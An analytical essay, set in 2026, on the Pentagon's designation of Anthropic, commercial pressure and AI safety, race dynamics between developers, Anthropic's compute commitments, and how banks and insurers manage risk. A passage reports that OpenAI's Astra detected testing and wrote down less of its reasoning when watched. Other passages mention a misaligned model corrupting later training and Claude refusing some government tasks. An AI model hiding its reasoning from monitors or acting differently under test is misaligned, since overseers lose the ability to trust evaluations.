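The D.C. Circuit majority focused on Anthropic's ability to build its restrictions into the model. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that because the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical system would fail when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company for openly adding safety restrictions, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

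Anthropic trains its model to refuse some requests as a safeguard against misuse, but a military commander who depends on the model sees the same training as a way for a supplier to disable equipment from a distance. This is a case of conflicting controls in which each organisation faces a different risk. The Pentagon's worry has some basis, because Claude had refused some tasks that government users requested, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems. But every developer can influence the models it trains, so the court's reasoning could apply to any supplier that sets limits the government dislikes.

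On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The ban on using Claude in defence contracts stands unless the court changes the ruling. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep checking where they use Claude, including indirectly. A contractor might find it simpler to drop Claude than to prove that no Pentagon project relies on it.

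The loss of one customer can spread to others. In March, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. His estimate allowed for customers who might interpret the ban more broadly than necessary. By October, Anthropic said it had already lost billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Anthropic had a reason to make the loss look large, because it needed to show the courts that the designation had harmed it.

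### Does safety win customers?

Anthropic has long argued that safety helps it sell. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says businesses value trust and reliability, so research on making models follow instructions also makes them more attractive to customers. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, found some support for this at Salesforce, a business software company. Nick Johnston, who manages its technology partnerships, said customers in finance and health care had pushed Salesforce to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure.

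But Kahn concluded that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did their work better, especially coding. The design company Figma, for example, chose Claude for a new product because of the quality of the code it wrote. In February 2026, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder (Fortune, 2026).

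The Pentagon dispute tested whether usage limits drive customers away, because Anthropic got weeks of publicity for refusing to drop its limits. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. On February 28, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the same day.

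Some of Claude's popularity predated the dispute. It ranked 42nd in Apple's App Store until Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, and it had then risen into the top ten by the time the dispute broke out, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. 9to5Mac reported that Claude held first place only briefly.

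Business customers did not desert Anthropic either. The payments company Ramp tracks what American businesses buy through its cards and invoices. Its *What drives AI adoption?* reports that the share of these businesses paying for Anthropic's products rose from 24.4% to 30.6% in the month of the designation. That was a record monthly gain, but the previous record came only a month earlier, so Anthropic was already growing unusually fast. The figures suggest that most businesses ignored the designation, but they do not show that many chose Anthropic because of its limits on military use.

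Fable 5 provides evidence in the other direction. It had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied, and one month after its return it accounted for only 11.4% of businesses' spending on Anthropic's models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. The comparable share of spending on OpenAI's models was 23% for its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Fable 5 cost about twice as much as Sol, and the analysts and investors Hammond interviewed mostly blamed its price. Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 soon overtook it. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Hammond that the retention rules had also held Fable 5 back. Anthropic had introduced those rules itself, three days before the government's order, although Hammond attributes them to the Trump administration.

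Customers have the most reason to pay for safety when it protects them. A bank benefits directly from a model that follows instructions and does not leak the bank's secrets. A classifier that stops a stranger from using the model to attack a hospital benefits the hospital, but it may do nothing for the bank except occasionally block its requests. Both kinds of safety can come from the same research, so Amodei's claim may be true of reliability even if safeguards against misuse drive some buyers away.

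Customers can also leave easily. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of businesses that use Anthropic or OpenAI use both. If one company's model refuses a task, these businesses can send it to the other's without signing a new contract. A developer therefore loses more customers over a safeguard when its rivals do not have it, as Anthropic expected with data retention.

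Anthropic later released Fable 5.1, which it estimated would cost 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents the model as a response to complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. Because Anthropic addressed all three at once, higher sales would not show which had mattered most. It could isolate the effect of retention by comparing customers who had zero-retention contracts with similar customers who did not. Both groups got the lower price, but only the first lost its privacy terms in June and later regained them.

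## How does commercial pressure change safety and security?

When customers can easily switch to a rival, an AI developer has a reason to release models quickly, which it can do partly by spending less time on safety and security. Studies of other industries suggest that companies short of money tend to have more accidents. But US nuclear plants did not become less safe after they began competing to sell power, and some AI developers have delayed models despite the pressure.

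### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so any increase in safety reduces a team's speed by the same amount.

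The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so the team values a rival's success as much as its own when e is 0 and considers it as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, neither of which knows how capable either team is. Suppose both start with a safety level of 0.8, and one considers cutting its level by 0.01:

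- The cut raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. A win is worth 0.8 on average and a loss is worth nothing, so the team gains 0.008.
- The team would have won half the time anyway. In those cases it now has an extra one-point chance of disaster, which costs it 0.005.

The gain is larger than the loss, so the team reduces its safety level. Its rival does the same, and both continue until their safety levels reach 0.5, where the gain and loss from another cut are each 0.005. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The chance of disaster is now 50%, yet each team is no more likely to win than if both had chosen total safety.

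With n teams, the equilibrium level of safety is µ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the chance of disaster in this case and three variations, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams | Two teams, µ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 56% |
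| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 42% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely in all three rows, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. A higher µ makes a disaster less likely, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. However, if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

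Information increases the danger because teams can use it to judge when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to have a chance of winning. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and one that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

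AI developers publish test scores and release models that rivals can try, so they know a lot about one another. Keeping capabilities secret might ease the pressure, but Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also keep teams from building the trust they need to reach an agreement. Secrecy would also leave regulators and customers less informed.

The model makes strong assumptions, so its percentages are not forecasts. It assumes that there is one race with one winner, that only the winner's safety matters, and that every team suffers equally from a disaster. Real developers release one AI model after another, share the market and can often repair a fault after release. Customers and courts may also punish a careless developer, which would make safety more attractive than it is in the model. But a company may care less about harm to outsiders than about its own losses, which would make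 safety less attractive.

The value of e also depends on a company's finances. A developer that can survive in second place has less reason to take risks than one that would go bankrupt.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus describes the costs of both too little safety and too much. According to the prospectus, an incident at any developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" (quoted in Boston 25 News). Anthropic therefore has a financial interest in its rivals' safety, but it cannot control how much they spend on it.

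Anthropic's own failures could also be expensive. It might discover a model's dangerous ability only after release, then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", according to a passage quoted in The New Republic. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could introduce security flaws or corrupt the training of later models. Anthropic adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

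But Anthropic also warns that safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals that do not adopt them. Slower progress matters because customers mostly buy new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A developer that released no models for six months would have none as new as those that brought in most of Anthropic's revenue.

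David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that this was a governance problem rather than an ordinary technology risk, because Anthropic wants investors' money to build more autonomous models while admitting that its safety work may not keep up. Companies list many unlikely risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so it is imperfect evidence of what they will do. It is better evidence that Anthropic's leaders see both dangers.

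### Usage-based sales and fixed computing costs

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to how much they use its models. Many of these customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. But Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing whether or not it needs it, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The company told investors that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments.

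A safeguard that drives away customers reduces a developer's profit more when its costs are fixed. Suppose a developer earns $70 billion a year and spends $60 billion on computing and $5 billion on everything else, leaving a profit of $5 billion. A strict new classifier then reduces its sales by 10%, or $7 billion. If the developer could also cut its computing by 10%, it would save $6 billion and still make $4 billion, but if its computing bill were fixed, it would lose $2 billion.

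Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon work much like the second case. They include a true-up, which means Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less than the agreed minimum. Mint's *Explained* notes that Anthropic can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a material breach. Microsoft's contract is slightly looser, because Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. The minimums for the three companies total $276.2 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

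Published totals for all of Anthropic's commitments vary widely. The company left the total blank in October, so news outlets relied on earlier documents or added up the contracts themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* combined minimums, maximums and estimates. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* gives an older figure from Reuters, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* gives one from Fortune. Anthropic published its own total on November 2, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, and updated it on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

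| Total | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft only | Sean |
| At least $475 billion | Future cloud purchases. Adding chip leases brings it to as much as $750 billion | Kahn |
| At least $518 billion | Expected spending over a decade, from an earlier confidential prospectus. About 80% was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use | IBTimes UK |
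| $542–567 billion | $417 billion in signed agreements, plus $125–150 billion in capacity reserved for 2028–2031 | UA.News |
| $782–807 billion | Every deal named in the October filing, including some that Anthropic can cancel | Tom's Hardware |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total on November 2, excluding $150–175 billion in possible payments with no fixed amount | National Law Review |
| $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease obligations in the November 10 update | EconoTimes |

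The last figure is the best measure of what Anthropic has committed to, but the payment dates matter more for its decisions today. It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year on average. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic therefore has to grow a good deal to pay for its computing out of sales.

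It is not about to run out of money, though. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what it owed for the following year, and its share sale in November raised another $81 billion. Amodei has said he plans computing purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what the company expects, so that it can still pay if demand is weak.

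Anthropic's problem in 2026 was mostly a shortage of computing capacity. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing. Short-term capacity usually costs more per unit. While customers want more than Anthropic can supply, a pause in training need not waste its reserved capacity, because some of those chips could serve customers. The same pause would cost far more if demand fell.

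Anthropic has also delayed a release when it badly needed money. In February 2025, its safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. He was closing a funding round that valued the company at over $61 billion, and rivals were about to launch their own models. He ordered more tests, which took almost a week and found the model less dangerous than feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Amodei called the decision painful. The delay shows that safety concerns could override a launch date, but it was short and the test results were favorable to Anthropic.

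OpenAI's release of Astra is less reassuring. The company had paused its largest training run to improve security, but testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway. This does not prove that competition was the reason, because OpenAI may have considered its other safeguards good enough.

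### When a rival has weaker safeguards

A clause added to OpenAI's safety framework in 2025 lets the company reduce its own requirements if a rival developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

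The case for the clause is that a safeguard prevents less harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival sells a model that will plan a cyberattack for anyone, blocking the same request may do little except send customers to the rival. Anthropic defended Fable 5 with a similar argument, that other models could find the same software flaws.

But a second unsafe model can add to the danger. It may be better at some kinds of attack, cheaper to use or available to people whom the first developer has banned. Several developers with similar clauses might also lower their standards in turn. Suppose a rival's safeguards block 50% of harmful requests and OpenAI cuts its own from 95% to 60% in response (the figures are illustrative). OpenAI's model would still be safer, but a third company could point to OpenAI to justify weakening its own safeguards. Armstrong and colleagues describe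 this as a ratchet, in which each team reduces its precautions slightly until none gains by going further.

The requirement to remain safer than the rival limits how far OpenAI can relax its safeguards. How strict that limit is depends on how OpenAI compares its safeguards with the rival's, since much of the evidence about a competitor's systems is private. Announcing the change would at least let outsiders object.

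Anthropic's policy once had a similar clause. Its 2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy* instead separates the precautions that Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it recommends for the whole industry. Because some of the strictest measures are only recommendations, this avoids lowering a fixed requirement during a race. The policy provides for delaying a dangerous AI model mainly when Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. This resembles the model with public information, in which only a team with a lead uses it for safety.

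Many of the developers' staff think this pressure is real. In an open letter, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development across all frontier developers, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which the newsletter writer thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

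### Evidence from older industries

There are too few AI developers to test statistically whether financial pressure makes them less safe. Other industries have longer records.

In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose studied data from 1957 to 1986 on 35 large US passenger airlines. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents, and the link was strongest among the smaller airlines. Rose compared accidents with the previous year's profit margins, which makes it less likely that the accidents caused the low profits. However, a badly run airline might have both low profits and poor maintenance, so the correlation does not prove that a shortage of money causes accidents.

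In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw came closer to isolating the effect of money. They matched the finances of US companies with government records of injuries at individual workplaces. Injury rates rose with a company's debt. They also rose after events that reduced its cash flow and fell after events that increased it. A sudden gain or loss of cash does not change how competent managers are, so this is stronger evidence that companies spend less on safety when they are short of cash. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that higher injury rates substantially reduced a company's value, so cutting safety spending could lose a company money in the long run.

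Evidence from nuclear power suggests that commercial pressure does not always make safety worse. When US states restructured their electricity markets, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Catherine Hausman tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) by comparing the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change over the same period at those that were not. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and it improved on some measures.

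A likely reason is that unsafe reactors are often unprofitable. A reactor earns nothing from the market while it is shut down, so its owner benefits from preventing the faults that cause shutdowns. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and the consolidation of ownership were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down. The federal safety regulator also remained in place under competition and could still close a dangerous plant.

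The three studies are compatible, because being short of money is different from having to compete. A profitable company in a competitive market can afford precautions, and has a reason to take them if accidents interrupt its sales. The danger is greatest when a company cannot pay for precautions or when others bear most of the harm.

This suggests that commercial pressure at AI developers should do the least damage to safety measures that keep a product running. It could do more damage to safeguards that mainly protect third parties, unless a court or regulator makes the developer pay for the harm.

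All three studies also rely on events common enough to count, such as injuries and minor accidents, so they provide little evidence about how commercial pressure affects the chance of a catastrophe. A company could have a good record on ordinary faults while neglecting a fault it has never experienced.

### When a developer goes bankrupt

Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, was once worth over $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, Futurism reported that month. The company had stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended chats in November 2025. That probably made the service safer, but it also removed part of the audience the business depended on.

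The lawsuits link safety risk to commercial risk, although it is unclear from the public record how much they contributed to the company's failure. Character.AI also had to compete with much larger developers whose general chatbots can play characters too.

The bankruptcy then created a privacy problem. A bankrupt company normally sells what it owns to repay creditors, and Character.AI's users had had intimate conversations with its characters. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of the chats. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said the service would keep running and user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

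A buyer that keeps the service running needs some of this data, because users would otherwise lose their conversations. But people who shared their secrets with one company now have to trust another that they did not choose. The usual defences against data theft do not help, because no intruder has to break in.

If a frontier developer went bankrupt, its model weights would be among its most valuable assets. Creditors would want the highest price for them, but the highest bidder might not have good security and working safeguards. Before a sale was complete, the company might also lose the staff who monitor misuse. A developer could prepare by setting aside money to keep its safeguards running and agreeing with regulators in advance on who may buy the weights.

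### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, will now begin in January instead of November, or later if Amodei is not satisfied with progress on safety. He said no incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

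Anthropic is using the time to improve both alignment and security. It had already moved dozens of employees to this work and is now moving more than 100 others. It has also built restricted computing clusters to protect the weights of its most sensitive models. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

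Amodei has also paused the general release of new frontier models until the company's misuse filters improve. He described the setbacks to internal and commercial launches as "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could use up much of a lead. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which would make each week of delay a bigger setback than before.

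Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the announcement because outsiders never saw the original November date and cannot check when training starts. The decision was also not new, since Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October prospectus. Its current products stayed on schedule, and Fable 5.2 went on sale ten days before the shares. These are good reasons to doubt that the announcement required much sacrifice that quarter. But Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move the training run, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

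Investors did not appear to punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this does not show that investors welcomed the delay, because the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) says the company sometimes accepts a short-term cost to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

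The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect can be this small because rivals keep working and Anthropic continues its own smaller-scale research. The estimate measures only the extra time before those capabilities arrive. The delay could do far more good than a three-day postponement if it prevented a theft of the model weights or made the next model better aligned.

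### Can competitors agree to slow down?

The race model suggests that developers would do better to slow down together. If both teams in the two-team example chose total safety, each would still have an even chance of winning, and there would be no risk of disaster. But either could then gain by cutting its precautions, so each would need a way to check that the other was keeping its promise.

Competition law makes it risky for AI developers to agree with each other to slow down. US antitrust law bans many agreements between competitors that restrict what they sell, because customers may end up with worse products or higher prices. Each company may still decide to slow down on its own, even if others later do the same.

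On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported that month. Similar public statements alone are not an agreement, so the subscribers will probably need evidence that the companies coordinated their plans. Even a weak case can make company lawyers cautious about what executives discuss with competitors, including joint safety work.

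Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would allow safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable because companies could use a safety agreement to delay a cheaper product or keep out a new competitor. Guidance could distinguish sharing information about dangerous flaws, which does little to restrict competition, from agreeing on release dates, which restricts it directly.

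A law that applied to every developer would make a private agreement unnecessary. Amodei wants Congress to make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Such a law would reduce the disadvantage of being the first US company to slow down, but it would not bind Chinese developers, which Amodei estimates are only 6 to 12 months behind.

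## How do banks and insurers manage correlated risks?

Banks and insurers estimate each of their risks separately, combine the estimates with an allowance for risks that tend to occur together, and hold enough capital to survive a very bad year. Many also have a chief risk officer who oversees the process. In the 2008 financial crisis, the allowance for risks occurring together proved far too small. Studies suggest that powerful risk managers make banks safer, but that appointing a chief risk officer is not enough. AI developers could copy the banks' scenario tests, but they lack the loss data to use their capital formulas.

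### One view of the whole company

A bank's risks arise in different departments. The mortgage department loses money when borrowers default, the trading desk when prices fall, and the treasury when other lenders charge the bank more. A fall in house prices can cause all three. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) quotes a May 2008 speech by Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Bernanke said that senior managers at some firms had not realised how much they stood to lose on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit. He said they knew about the mortgages on their own books but not about their exposure through complex securities, off-balance-sheet companies and trading partners.

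Enterprise risk management is meant to prevent this. It usually starts with a risk appetite, the board's statement of how much risk the company will accept. For example, a board might accept a 1-in-200 chance of losing more than $5 billion in a year. Managers then divide that limit between departments. *Risk governance*, a study of US banks, found that banks that adopted such practices at board level performed significantly better afterwards.

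The company also keeps a common register of its main risks, which lists an owner, an estimated likelihood and cost, and the measures against it for each risk. If every department uses the same scale and states its assumptions, a reader can see, for example, that the mortgage department and the trading desk are both relying on house prices to stay high.

Most large financial companies divide responsibility for these risks into three lines:

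1. Business units take risks and control them day to day. A loan officer checks a borrower's income, for instance.
2. The risk function, under the chief risk officer, sets limits, adds up the company's total risk and challenges the business units.
3. Internal auditors check whether the business units and the risk function do what they are supposed to, and report to the board.

The division exists because a trader whose bonus depends on this year's profit has a reason to ignore a loss that might come in five years. A chief executive who wants the company to grow may have the same reason, so many risk officers can also go directly to the board. According to *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, required bank holding companies with at least $50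 billion in assets to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

### How insurers add up their risks

Capital is what a company owns beyond what it owes, so it can absorb losses. Under Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, an insurer must hold enough to cover its unexpected losses in all but the worst one year in 200. The insurer first works out the capital, C, that it would need for each risk alone. It then combines them:

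total = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ·Cᵢ·Cⱼ)

Here i and j each range over all the risks, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between risks i and j. Each risk has a correlation of 1 with itself. The other correlations come from a table in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009) whose only values are 0, 0.25 and 0.5.

Suppose an insurer needs $100 million for market losses, $100 million for defaults by companies that owe it money, and $100 million for life insurance claims. The directive sets the correlation between each pair of these risks at 0.25. With three risks, the formula has nine terms:

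- Three terms pair a risk with itself. Each is 1 × 100 × 100, or 10,000, which makes 30,000.
- Six terms pair two different risks. Each is 0.25 × 100 × 100, or 2,500, which makes 15,000.

The square root of 45,000 is about 212, so the insurer needs $212 million. The answer depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation between each pair | Capital needed |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | $173 million |
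| 0.25 | $212 million |
| 0.5 | $245 million |
| 0.75 | $274 million |
| 1 (simple addition) | $300 million |

The $88 million difference between $300 million and $212 million is the diversification benefit. The insurer can hold less capital because it is unlikely to have its worst year for all three risks at once.

The formula relies on linear correlation, so it can give the wrong total when losses do not follow a bell curve. CEIOPS (2010), the committee of European supervisors that advised on the correlations, gave an example. An insurer has two independent risks, and reinsurance or hedging stops it from losing more than $20 million on either (the amounts are scaled up here). With the correct correlation of 0, the formula gives $28 million, but a simulation shows that the insurer needs $34 million. The formula would give $34 million only if the insurer entered a correlation of 0.445.

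CEIOPS therefore recommended choosing the correlation that produces the right total, even if it differs from the correlation in the historical data. That makes sense, but the supervisor has to know roughly what the right total is.

### Correlations in the 2008 crisis

Many market risks that had shown little connection in ordinary years got worse together in 2008. An index of world share prices fell 40% that year and US house prices fell 19%, while the extra interest that riskier borrowers paid rose by an unprecedented amount. CEIOPS noted that these changes reinforced one another. For example, a recession reduces companies' profits, which lowers share prices and makes defaults more likely, and worried investors then sell other assets too.

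In the example above, an insurer that assumed a correlation of 0.25 would hold $212 million in capital. If the right figure for a crisis were 0.75, it would need $274 million. It would be $62 million short even if every department had estimated its own risk correctly.

Supervisors from five countries reviewed how large financial firms had coped with the early part of the crisis. They found that the firms with heavy losses had relied too much on credit ratings and past data, and had not tested themselves against future shocks. For example, according to Ellul and Yerramilli, the supervisors found that several firms owned corporate bonds along with contracts that would pay out if the borrower defaulted, and recorded no net risk on these pairs. The firms assumed that the prices of the bonds and the contracts would keep moving together as they had in the past.

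The European insurance supervisors' committee, CEIOPS, responded by proposing higher correlations. It proposed raising the correlation between share prices and credit spreads (the extra interest on riskier debt) from 0.25 to 0.75. Together, its changes would have increased the capital insurers needed for market risk by about 26%. Some respondents objected that correlations should not be based on a single crisis, so CEIOPS examined older data. But its test of all the market correlations together covered only 12 years, the longest period with data on all the main risks, and credit spreads had jumped only twice in that time. For life insurance, CEIOPS found no suitable data on correlations and relied on expert opinion.

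### Stress tests

Banks and insurers can use a stress test to assess their combined losses without estimating the correlations between risks, because every department works from the same scenario. The company chooses a severe but plausible event, and each department estimates how much it would lose. The risk function checks that the departments have made consistent assumptions, adds up the losses and compares the total with the company's capital.

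Suppose a bank can lose $4 billion before its capital falls below the legal minimum. It tests a scenario in which house prices fall 25% and unemployment doubles (all figures are illustrative).

| Department | What happens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | More borrowers default, and their homes sell for less | $1.8 billion |
| Trading | Securities backed by mortgages lose value | $1.2 billion |
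| Business lending | Builders and shops go bankrupt | $0.9 billion |
| Treasury | Other lenders charge the bank more | $0.6 billion |
| Total | | $4.5 billion |

No single department would lose more than the bank can afford, but their combined losses would exceed that amount by $500 million. The bank could then raise capital, make fewer risky loans or sell some of its securities before a crisis begins.

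A bank can also run a reverse stress test, in which staff assume that the bank has failed and ask what could have caused the failure. This helps them find dangerous combinations of risks that they would not have thought to test.

A stress test does not show how likely its scenario is, and it covers only events that somebody thought of. Managers may also choose a mild scenario because a severe one would force them to raise money or give up profitable business. For this reason, regulators often set the scenario for the largest banks.

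### Does a strong risk function make banks safer?

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in a later version of their study, examined 72 listed US bank holding companies that together owned 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They scored each company's risk function for every year from 1994 to 2009, using six measures:

- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
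- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had financial experience
- whether the committee met more often than average

The measure of large losses was the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year, which was 4.7% across the sample. When a company's score rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, this measure was about 13% lower the next year. For an average company, that would mean a fall of about 4.1% instead of 4.7%. Companies with high scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

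Strong risk managers may prevent reckless decisions, or cautious companies may both hire strong risk managers and take fewer risks. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture. They also used other statistical methods to allow for changes in attitudes to risk, but they accept that the two explanations are very hard to separate. They initially found one sign that strong risk functions had kept companies away from risky mortgage securities, but it disappeared when they allowed more fully for company size.

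By 2008 every company in one sample had a chief risk officer or an equivalent, and many still suffered heavy losses. The losses may have depended on how much power that person had. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that, among 372 US banks, having a chief risk officer on the executive board made no measurable difference to share returns between July 2007 and December 2008.

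Who the chief risk officer reported to did seem to matter. After allowing for size, capital and other differences, share returns were about 24 percentage points higher than at other banks if the officer reported directly to the board, and about 28 points lower if the officer reported to the chief executive. But only 85 of the banks had published enough information for this comparison. At seven of those the officer reported to the board, and at six to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could have changed the result a great deal.

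Aebi and colleagues also found that banks with a risk committee did worse unless the committee met often. They estimated that the committee had to meet six or seven times a year before the overall effect became positive, and the average committee met about four times. They warn that stronger risk management may reduce a bank's returns in good years, which helps explain why shareholders do not always demand it.

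The Dodd-Frank Act forced some banks to add a risk committee or a chief risk officer, which allowed a better test of whether these reduce risk. Balasubramanyan and colleagues followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They compared banks that had to add one with banks that already had one, and then compared banks just above and just below the law's size thresholds. They found that neither reduced risk. Banks did become less risky after the law passed, but the new committees and officers do not appear to be the reason.

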